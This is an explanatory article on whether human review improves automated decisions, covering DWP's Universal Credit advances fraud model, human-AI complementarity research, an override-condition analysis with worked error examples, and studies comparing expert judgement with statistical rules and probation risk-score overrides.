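# Does human review improve automated decisions? The evidence, and the problem of measuring performance

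## What is compared, and what performance can mean

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines a machine's output on a case and can change it, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal. Strictly speaking, an automated decision is one that the machine's output settles without anyone judging the case. Welfare agencies, banks, courts and hospitals use human review, and many laws require it. The usual reasoning is that machines make mistakes and a person looking at the same case will catch some of them. But reviewers also make mistakes, and researchers disagree about which effect is larger. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people compare different pairs of things or count different things as good performance.

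### A benefit request, scored and checked

New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the system, high-risk requests go to an official, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The official sees no risk score and does not know that the model flagged the case.

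DWP describes this human decision as the "ultimate safeguard", and a spokesperson quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* said that real people always make the final call. That holds for the requests the model refers, but if the model rates a request as low risk and no other fraud control stops it, DWP pays automatically, so the payment is an automated decision in the claimant's favour.

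One side of the dispute expects the officials to improve on the model because they may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the reviewer can see and the machine cannot, such as a document that explains an odd-looking address. The other side expects them to add errors. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, concluded that human intervention does not always improve an automated system's results and can worsen them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, lists the belief that people and machines work better together among several flawed assumptions. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), an online experiment with 292 people, found that participants'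 adjustments made predictions less accurate, and that participants were less likely to adjust the predictions with the largest errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) called the literature as a whole inconclusive.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion come up throughout this literature. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than the alternative, often after seeing the machine make a mistake.

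DWP's own figures cannot settle the dispute for its model. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, found the model 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. But officials judged the cases in both groups, and DWP counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment. An official who wrongly refuses an honest claimant therefore raises the model's measured success, and one who pays a fraudster lowers it. The figure measures how well the model finds requests that officials will refuse, and it does not show how often those officials are wrong.

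### Three arrangements

To find out what review does, a researcher must compare at least two of three arrangements: the human alone, the machine alone, and the two combined. DWP has used the first and the third. It used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified the claimant's circumstances before paying an advance. Now officials work with a model. Under the machine alone, DWP would refuse every high-risk request without an official looking at it. It does not do this, so it has no record of the results.

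"Combined system" covers a range of designs. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a scale by the economist Alex Albright with four steps: people decide without machine information, people are given predictions, people are given predictions with recommendations, and rules dictate the outcome. The two middle steps can produce different decisions from the same scores. Judges in Kentucky already had risk ratings for defendants when a 2011 law added a recommendation to set no money bail for those rated low or moderate risk. Lenient decisions rose by 50 percent for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, although the scoring method had not changed.

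Researchers use two standards for a combined system. It achieves augmentation if it does better than the human alone, and synergy if it does better than both the human alone and the machine alone. Neither standard exactly measures whether review improves automated decisions, which depends only on whether the combined system does better than the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine with the same accuracy, 73 percent, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55 percent and the combined system 69, which was better than people alone but worse than the machine alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone reached 81 percent and the combined system 90, which was better than either alone.

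| Comparison | What it tests | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system against human alone | Augmentation: does advice help people? | +14 points | +9 points |
| Combined system against machine alone | Does review help the machine? | −4 points | +17 points |
| Combined system against the better of the two | Synergy | −4 points | +9 points |

On the hotel reviews, it would be accurate to report either that people decide better with the machine or that people made the machine's decisions worse. The opposite result is also possible. Had the combined system scored 78 percent on the birds, review would have improved on the machine alone by five points but done worse than people alone.

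The hotel pattern is more typical. Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, all of which measured the three arrangements. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations of individual scores. The combined system scored 0.64 higher than the human alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of human and machine. The second difference varied widely, depending partly on whether the human or the machine was better alone. For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a gain of 0.53 over the human alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two.

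The second of those 2026 figures rests on far less evidence. The paper has 1,955 results for augmentation but only 171, about one in eleven, from experiments that also tested the machine alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. AI agents also searched for the studies and extracted the data, with small human checks. Even so, two nearly separate sets of studies agree, which gives the findings some support.

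Researchers have reason to test only augmentation where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the practical choice is then between a person with the tool and a person without it. But such a study cannot show that a reviewer makes an automated system more accurate, because it has no machine-alone arm.

### Which cases the reviewer sees

Review takes three main forms. A person may have to act on every case before the decision takes effect, the strict sense of "human in the loop". A person may see only the cases that the system escalates. Or a person may look at a case only after somebody appeals, which is the form British data law now favours. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, quotes the UK regulator's description of recent amendments as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a "right of challenge with safeguards". An agency can combine these forms. DWP, for example, escalates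 high-risk requests to officials, and claimants can appeal against the officials' decisions.

The form of review limits which errors a reviewer can find. Someone who checks only denials won't find wrongful payments, and someone who hears only appeals won't see claimants who were wrongly refused but didn't appeal. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions partly addresses this problem by sending officials a random sample of the requests its model rates as low-risk, so that it can estimate how much fraud the model misses.

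Systems can also refer cases to a person when the machine is uncertain. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes two cut-off scores. The machine accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and passes the rest to a person. Widening the band between them gives the reviewer more of the doubtful cases and more work, but cases on which the machine is confidently wrong remain outside the band. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It warns that a system without an explicit mechanism for handing over such cases may simply continue processing them.

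### Counting errors in 1,000 claims

An invented example illustrates the error measures. A machine decides 1,000 benefit claims, 200 of them from people who are not entitled. It denies 200 claims, 160 rightly and 40 wrongly. It pays the other 800, including 40 from people who are not entitled.

The machine is meant to detect claims without entitlement, so these are the "positives". It produces a false positive when it denies an entitled person, and a false negative when it pays someone who is not entitled. There are 40 of each. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 920 in 1,000, or 92 percent.

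The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing to be predicted is true, here 20 percent. It affects both accuracy and the share of denials that are mistaken. Suppose that only 2 percent of 1,000 claimants lacked entitlement, and that the machine still denied 80 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. It would deny 16 people rightly and 49 wrongly. Three in four denials would be mistakes, yet accuracy would rise to 94.7 percent, and a machine that paid everybody would score 98 percent. A ratio such as DWP's 2.9 also leaves the base rate unknown. The ratio would be the same if officials refused 2 percent of the random sample and 5.8 percent of the model's referrals, or 20 percent and 58 percent.

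Most such systems produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the prediction triggers an action. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If the agency lowered its threshold until the machine denied 260 claims, 180 rightly and 80 wrongly, false negatives would fall from 40 to 20 and false positives would rise from 40 to 80.

Two further measures describe the scores themselves. A system is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that among 100 claims with a score of 0.3, about 30 lack entitlement. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two claims without entitlement score 0.9 and 0.4, and three valid claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The claim without entitlement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is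 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Halving every score would leave the AUC at 0.83, but a system that had been calibrated no longer would be. This matters to an office that uses the scores to decide which cases a person should see. The office also can't determine from a good AUC where to put the threshold.

### What a reviewer of denials changes

Now the agency has an official check all 200 denials. The official reverses 20 of the 40 wrongful ones and 24 of the 160 rightful ones. Among the cases reviewed, the catch rate (the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses) is 50 percent, and the false-override rate (the share of its right decisions that the reviewer reverses) is 15 percent. The review still adds more errors than it corrects, because the false-override rate applies to four times as many cases.

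| | Machine alone | With review of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongful payments | 40 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Total cost, if a wrongful denial costs 10 and a wrongful payment 1 | 440 | 264 |

Accuracy falls by four cases in 1,000, so someone who measures review by accuracy will conclude that the official made the system worse. But if leaving an entitled person without money is ten times as bad as paying someone who should not have been paid, the same 44 reversals prevented 200 units of harm and caused 24, reducing total harm by 176.

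The weight of ten is a value judgement, and people with different responsibilities will choose different weights. A wrongful payment loses public money and can also harm the claimant, who may later have to repay it. In this example, the weight need not be precise, because review reduces total harm whenever a wrongful denial counts for more than 1.2 times as much as a wrongful payment. Readers can apply their own weights if an evaluation reports both kinds of reversal, but reporting only the change in accuracy gives both errors equal weight.

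### Consistency, equal treatment, speed, expense and later outcomes

Error costs still leave out much that agencies and claimants care about, including consistency. Of the 160 people whom the machine rightly denied, the official mistakenly paid 24, perhaps with nothing in their circumstances to distinguish them from the other 136. A machine applying a fixed rule treats identical files identically. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price 2023), which the EDPS quotes on this point, warns that human bias can undermine that consistency. An agency can test for inconsistency by giving the same files to several reviewers and counting how often they agree.

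Equal treatment is separate from consistency, since a consistent system can still burden one group more than another. DWP found that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, while officials refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate. Non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to go through a check that ended in payment. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but only 0.58 times as likely to be refused after referral. DWP judged the concern about discrimination minimal but said that it would retrain the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, later examined the system and took no further action. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states its assurance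 that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and its view that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. A model that does not use nationality can still refer one group more often if the characteristics it does use are more common in that group.

Delay is easier to measure. Requests that the model referred and an official then approved took a median of one day to pay, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had stopped. A day's delay may matter a good deal to somebody who has asked for an advance to buy food. As for expense, Civil Service World put the model's returns at no more than about £1.6 million a year and reported that DWP did not say whether they exceeded what it had spent on the tool. In the invented example, checking 200 denials saves 176 units, so review is worthwhile only if each check costs less than 0.88 of a unit, slightly less than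 the harm of one wrongful payment.

Later outcomes are the hardest to include. A refused claimant may fall behind with the rent, and officials who rely on a model for years may lose the skill to work without it. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. Some later outcomes are never observed. McKay points out that a lender discovers its mistake when a borrower defaults, but cannot observe whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, and that this asymmetry may make decision-makers harsher. A benefits office that judges its reviewers by the mistakes it discovers could penalize them for the 24 wrongful payments and give them no credit for the 20 people they kept from a wrongful denial.

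## When a reviewer can raise accuracy, in theory

The official who checked the 200 denials reversed half of the wrongful ones but still lowered accuracy, because the machine's denials were right four times as often as they were wrong. The same arithmetic gives an exact condition for when review raises the accuracy of any yes-or-no decision.

### The override condition

Suppose that a machine is right in a share *a* of all cases and that a reviewer examines every one, with catch rate *c* and false-override rate *f*. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong decision always makes it right, and reversing a right decision always makes it wrong. The right decisions after review are those that the machine got right and the reviewer left alone, plus those that the machine got wrong and the reviewer reversed:

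accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting the machine's own accuracy leaves (1 − a)c − af, the errors caught minus the errors introduced. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

c/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct, which rise steeply as its accuracy approaches 100 percent. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions when one reviewer catches 40 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly reverses 5 percent of its correct decisions, so that c/f is 8.

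| Machine's accuracy | c/f needed | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 40 | 84% |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 | 49.5 | 94.45% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Their review raises accuracy if the machine is less than 88.9 percent accurate and lowers it if the machine is more accurate than that. To improve on the machine that is 99 percent accurate while still catching 40 percent of its errors, the reviewer would have to wrongly reverse fewer than about one in 250 of its right decisions.

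The ratio c/f measures how much more often the reviewer objects when the machine is wrong than when it is right. By Bayes' rule, review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct. In the three cases in the table, the share of correct overrides is 67, 47 and 7 percent. An agency can test whether review raises accuracy with fairly little work, because it needs to establish the right answer only for a sample of overridden cases.

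A reviewer who ignores the machine and decides every case afresh raises accuracy only if they are more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer has to override selectively. A reviewer who never overrides the machine leaves its accuracy unchanged, but can still achieve augmentation. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their own unaided performance by always following the advice of a more accurate machine.

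### When one mistake costs more than the other

Unequal costs change the condition, and they change it differently for denials and payments. Let *a* now be the share of the machine's denials that are right. Reversing a wrongful denial saves the cost of a wrongful denial, and reversing a rightful one incurs the cost of a wrongful payment. Checking denials reduces total harm if

c/f > a/(1 − a) × (cost of a wrongful payment ÷ cost of a wrongful denial)

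The official in the earlier example had a c/f of 3.3, below the 4 needed to raise accuracy. If a wrongful denial is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the requirement drops to 0.4, which the official easily exceeds. For a reviewer of payments, the same weighting raises the requirement tenfold. The machine made 760 right payments and 40 wrong ones, odds of 19 to 1, so the reviewer would need a c/f above 190. An agency that weighs errors this way should want officials to reverse denials readily but payments almost never.

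The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyze a decision about whether to invest, where the best policy is to invest whenever the probability of success exceeds the ratio of cost to payoff. The equivalent rule for the benefit official is to reverse a denial whenever the claimant has more than a one in eleven chance of being entitled. An official who follows this rule may be wrong in most overrides and still reduce harm.

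### Private information and shared evidence

A high c/f is easiest to explain when the reviewer has private information. Suppose a tenth of wrongly denied claimants can produce a document that proves their entitlement, the machine cannot read it, and the official overrides a denial only when shown it. Then c is 0.10 and f is zero, and review of denials helps however accurate the machine is. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who learns things from talking with patients that an algorithm working from medical records lacks. Reviewers may still use such information badly, as the records of judges' overrides will show.

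Private information can also help when it is far from conclusive. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1 percent of patients. A doctor and a machine each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5 percent chance of disease, but flags from both raise it to 83.1 percent. This increase depends on the two using different evidence, rather than reading the same X-ray, so that a false alarm by one does not make a false alarm by the other more likely.

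Amin and his co-authors build this into a general model. They treat the evidence as a large pool of small clues and define overlap as the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Someone who allowed correctly for overlap would never do worse after seeing the machine's output, and would always add something to it. But people may count shared clues twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. For example, a caseworker who notices missed payments in a file might take a high risk score as confirmation, although the machine calculated the score largely from those same payments.

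The model assumes normally distributed clues, squared error as the measure of loss, and a person who neglects the correlation entirely. Its results depend on the machine's precision, which is high when its estimates cluster tightly around the truth. If the person's clues are as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, the formulas give these ranges:

- At an overlap of 0.45, the combined system beats both parties until the machine is about 1.55 times as precise as the person.
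- At 0.67, it beats both only while the machine is between 0.68 and 1.10 times as precise. A weaker machine makes the person worse, and a stronger one does better alone.
- Above 0.75, there is no level of machine precision at which the combined system is best.

Amin and colleagues conclude that machines will eventually do better alone than with human reviewers if machines keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. But their machine can use only the clues available to it, which limits its precision. Where much of the evidence is never recorded in a database, the machine may not reach that point.

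### Errors unlike the machine's

Even without private information, a reviewer can help by making different mistakes from the machine. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a person paired with a machine would be more accurate than either two people or two machines. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition systems sorted distorted pictures into 16 classes, and a statistical model combined their answers. The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a machine's underlying scores, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

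The mixed pair could win even when one member was less accurate than the other, so a reviewer can help without being as accurate as the machine. But the pair won only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. Lower correlation widens that range, but it stays limited even when the correlation is zero. These results describe what a statistical combiner can achieve after training on pictures with known answers. The participants did not see the machine's output, so the results do not show what a reviewer who sees it would do.

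Donahue and her co-authors divide cases into types and assume that, within each type, the combined system's average error lies between the person's and the machine's. Under this assumption, synergy requires the person to be better on some types and the machine on others, and the person's influence on the result must vary between types. In their example, doctors grade disease severity from 0 to 5 for two equally common types of patient. The table gives the average errors, measured in grades.

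| | Doctor alone | Machine alone | Weight on the doctor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller differences: type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Smaller differences: type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences: type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Larger differences: type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

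The doctor relies on the machine to the same extent in both scenarios, and the average error of each party alone is also the same. Only the second scenario produces synergy, because the doctor's and the machine's strengths differ more there. In general, when the machine has the lower average error, synergy requires the gap between the two averages, multiplied by the average weight on the person, to be smaller than the covariance across types between the weight on the person and the machine's disadvantage. This product is 0.125 in both scenarios, while the covariance rises from 0.10 in the first to 0.175 in the second.

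Under these assumptions, synergy always means a higher average error for at least one type of case than the person would have alone. In the second scenario, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types coincide with social groups, that is a serious objection to judging the system by its overall average error.

The assumption that the combined error always lies between the two separate errors excludes some useful kinds of cooperation. If a doctor guesses one grade too high and the machine one grade too low, their average is correct. Pooling independent evidence, as with the two flags for the rare disease, can also beat both parties on the same type of case. So the finding that synergy is impossible when one party is better on every type applies to systems that choose or compromise between two answers, and doesn't rule out gains from pooling evidence.

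### Knowing whom to trust

A reviewer also has to know which of their disagreements with the machine to act on. Even a rough sense of this helps. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. At the heaviest distortion, using these ratings as well as the answers raised the pair's accuracy from 63.6 to 68.6 percent. The gain shrank to one percentage point when the method for combining their answers already used the machine's confidence and a model of the mistakes each typically makes.

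However, confidence alone can mislead. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and a machine who each give a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that a rule that does at least as well as the less accurate party in every possible setting must essentially always follow the same party. An invented set of 20 cases shows how a sensible rule can fail.

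| Number of cases | Machine's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" | True answer | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes | No |

Each party gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent in 15 of the 20 cases and 40 percent in the other 5. Both are calibrated, because the answer is "yes" in 12 of those 15 cases and 2 of those 5. Each alone would get 15 cases right. Following whoever is more confident gets only 12 right, as does averaging the probabilities. But someone with a record of these pairs of probabilities and their outcomes could get all 20 right by answering "no" whenever the two probabilities differ and "yes" otherwise.

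The theorem makes an exception for following one party unless the other is certain. A calibrated party who is certain is always right, so a calibrated reviewer who reverses only obvious mistakes is safe. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough, because the reviewer may be right less often than that when the machine disagrees. Peng and colleagues argue that a guarantee for any other strategy requires independent predictions or data on how both parties' predictions relate to outcomes.

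This worst-case result shows that every such rule fails in at least one setting, but it does not show how often real tasks resemble the bad settings. It therefore cannot by itself explain why Vaccaro and her co-authors found synergy to be uncommon. A reviewer who reads the file may also have information beyond the two probabilities.

Byun and Wilder study a decision-maker who knows how reliable their own forecasts are but is unsure how closely the machine's forecasts track the truth. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the machine has at least some minimum value, the person is guaranteed to do better than they would alone by shifting slightly towards the part of the machine's forecast that their own forecast does not predict. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when the correlation is small compared with the machine's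 minimum value and the person's own error. Both guarantees concern augmentation only. On forecasting and social-science benchmarks, the errors of people and large language models were positively correlated. Instructing the models to consider factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a reviewer's performance with two benchmarks. The lower is the result of always following the human or always following the machine, whichever is better on average. The upper is the best result anyone could achieve by choosing between the two on each case, using all the visible information. The paper then divides a real reviewer's shortfall from the upper benchmark into the loss from following the machine too often or too rarely, and the loss from following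 it on the wrong cases.

The second kind of loss can be large even when the first is zero. Suppose two reviewers each override 85 of 1,000 decisions by a machine that is 90 percent accurate. One reverses 40 errors and 45 correct decisions, which lowers accuracy to 89.5 percent. The other reverses 60 errors and 25 correct decisions, which raises it to 93.5 percent. Telling both reviewers to trust the machine more would not address the difference between them.

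Guo and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments. In an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, the ceiling was barely above the floor, so reviewers had little room to show synergy. In another, on law-school admission questions, participants achieved synergy but fell well short of the ceiling, mostly because they accepted advice on the wrong questions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents a related framework for measuring how much useful information a machine adds to what people already use. People gained more from models that added more of this information, which supports choosing an advisory model for the information it adds as well as for its accuracy.

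### Rare errors, fatigue and lost practice

The override condition treats c and f as fixed, but both may get worse as the machine improves. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic argument. It concerns industrial plants where designers had automated routine control and left operators to watch for faults. People cannot keep close watch for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill, yet the faults that require them to step in tend to be unusual and difficult. Designers had installed the automatic system because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

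When a machine is 99 percent accurate, only one file in a hundred contains an error for the reviewer to catch. If boredom halves the earlier reviewer's catch rate to 0.20 and the false-override rate doesn't change, c/f falls from 8 to 4, and the reviewer raises accuracy only when the machine is less than 80 percent accurate. As machines improve, reviewers therefore need a higher c/f to raise accuracy, but the rarity of errors makes that ratio harder to reach. The comparison with a control room is not exact, since an official who reads every file still handles cases all day. An agency could also preserve skill by having officials decide some cases without the machine.

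Seeing the machine's answer can also weaken review by making people's errors more like the machine's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports this pattern among people who had AI assistance. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. But in an experiment on predicting re-arrest that Guo and his co-authors later reanalyzed, the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between people who did this and people who saw the prediction from the start.

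### Reviewing every case or only the doubtful ones

An agency can avoid some of these problems by sending people only the cases where the machine's confidence is low. Suppose a machine that is 90 percent accurate decides 1,000 cases. It makes 20 errors in the 800 high-confidence cases and 80 in the 200 low-confidence cases. The reviewer again has a catch rate of 0.40 and a false-override rate of 0.05.

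Reviewing every case lowers accuracy to 89.5 percent, as before. The reviewer catches 32 errors and introduces 6 among the doubtful cases, but catches only 8 and introduces 39 among the confident ones. If the agency refers only the doubtful cases, accuracy rises to 92.6 percent and the reviewer does a fifth of the work. The reviewer's c/f of 8 is higher than the odds that the machine is right in the doubtful group, which are 1.5, and lower than the odds in the confident group, which are 39.

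Selective referral is more accurate than full review when the reviewer would add more errors than they removed in the cases held back. Full review does better if the reviewer has information the system lacks and can use it to catch confident mistakes. If the reviewer caught 20 percent of errors in the confident group and reversed only 0.2 percent of correct decisions, checking those 800 files would remove four errors and add fewer than two, though the agency would still have to decide whether that gain was worth the time.

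Referral can also fail on the doubtful cases. The machine's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or the cases that are hard for the machine may be just as hard for people. With a catch rate of 0.25 and a false-override rate of 0.20 on the 200 doubtful cases, the reviewer would remove 20 errors and add 24.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found both problems. They put questions on general knowledge, long texts, deception and other subjects to more than 420 people and the language model GPT-5-mini. On the test questions, the model alone scored 68.9 percent and the participants' majority vote scored 49.9 percent. Choosing between them by confidence scored 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so perfect referral could have added at most about nine points.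 On the deception questions, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5).

The questions on which the model was least confident were also hard for people. On 122 of them, unaided participants scored 28.4 percent and the model 37.7 percent. Combining their answers by confidence was more accurate than either alone in an analysis of individual participants, but the gain was not statistically significant when majority votes were used. Showing participants the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

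The experiment is not conclusive evidence against referral, because it was too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably. It also used only one model and members of the public, who lack the private information that a caseworker or doctor might have. Xu and colleagues found that people and the model tended to miss different kinds of deception, so referring cases using a better signal than confidence might raise accuracy. Software can learn such a signal from past cases, a method called learning to defer, but only if the agency has records of the reviewers' judgements, the model's judgements and the true outcomes.

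Another design limits the person's options instead of letting them override the machine. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. The machine ruled out some moves and the player chose among the rest. It left more moves open when it rated several about equally. The researchers used trial games to find how much choice worked best. Players with this support scored about 30 percent higher than players alone and just over 2 percent higher than the machine alone.

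The player did not have to judge when to trust the machine, but could not choose a good move that it had ruled out. In a yes-or-no decision, the machine could only leave both answers open or remove one, which would settle the case. This would be selective referral in which the person decides without a recommendation, so its success would again depend on whether the machine can identify the cases that people judge better.

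## Comparisons of expert judgement with statistical rules since 1954

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before agencies had machine-learning models to review. In the usual design, an expert and a formula predict outcomes for the same cases, such as which patients will relapse or which prisoners will reoffend, and the researcher scores both against what later happened. The expert weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. The formula may be as simple as a points table that a clerk could add up. A fair test uses new cases, because any formula looks more accurate on the cases used to build it.

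This design compares the human alone with the machine alone, so it doesn't show what happens when the expert reviews the formula's answer.

### Results since 1954

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about 20, and the statistical formula did at least as well as the clinicians in practically all of them. By the 1990s there were 136, which Grove and Meehl reviewed in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64.

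The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgements of the risk of offending. Scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind better than unstructured judgement did.

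Formulas have an advantage over experts because they are more consistent and because experts often never learn how their predictions turned out. People also seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it. For example, a psychologist may be the only one able to notice that a patient is confused, but a formula can then use that observation as an input.

*Betting Against the Odds*, a study of overrides in adult corrections, notes that recent work has partly revived the debate. Structure seems to improve human judgement, since assessors who work through a fixed list of risk factors before giving their own rating have predicted reoffending about as well as statistical tools. Many comparisons in the 1996 count were also ties, so review by people whose mistakes differ from the machine's could still improve decisions.

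A few early studies let experts see the formula's answer. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes one in which clinicians used intelligence test results to detect progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. Using the same data, inexperienced clinicians were right in 63 percent of cases and experienced clinicians in 58 percent. When they could also see the rule's answer, the inexperienced group reached 68 percent and the experienced group 75 percent. Both groups improved but remained less accurate than the rule alone, which is augmentation without synergy. Adding these clinicians as reviewers of the rule would have reduced accuracy by 8 to 15 percentage points.

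### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. The formula takes no account of broken legs because hardly anybody in the data had one.

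A broken leg is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that the professor will stay at home. Most facts that strike an expert as exceptional are weaker evidence. If the odds are 9 to 1 that the professor will go, a new fact justifies the opposite prediction only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. This is the override condition applied to a single clue. If the professor looked tired at lunch, and tiredness is twice as common among those who stay at home, his chance of going falls from 90 to 82 percent, and the prediction should stand.

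Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula's conclusions saw too many exceptions, and spoiled more right conclusions than they corrected wrong ones. They thought clinicians who overrode the formula less often might outperform it, but added that nobody had tested this adequately.

### Overrides of offender risk scores

Probation services have since produced much more direct evidence about human review. Many use a tool that converts facts about an offender into a score and then into a risk level, which an officer may change. Researchers can therefore compare how well the tool's original level and the final level, after any change by the officer, predict re-arrest for the same people.

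The largest of these studies concerns the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which US federal probation officers use. It scores people from 0 to 18 on 15 risk factors and sorts them into four risk levels. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had overridden the level for 27,480 of them (10.6 percent), nearly always raising it. The table shows the AUC for re-arrest in this group, using the levels before and after the override.

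| Reason for the override | People | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies (violence, mental illness, youth) | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **All overrides** | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

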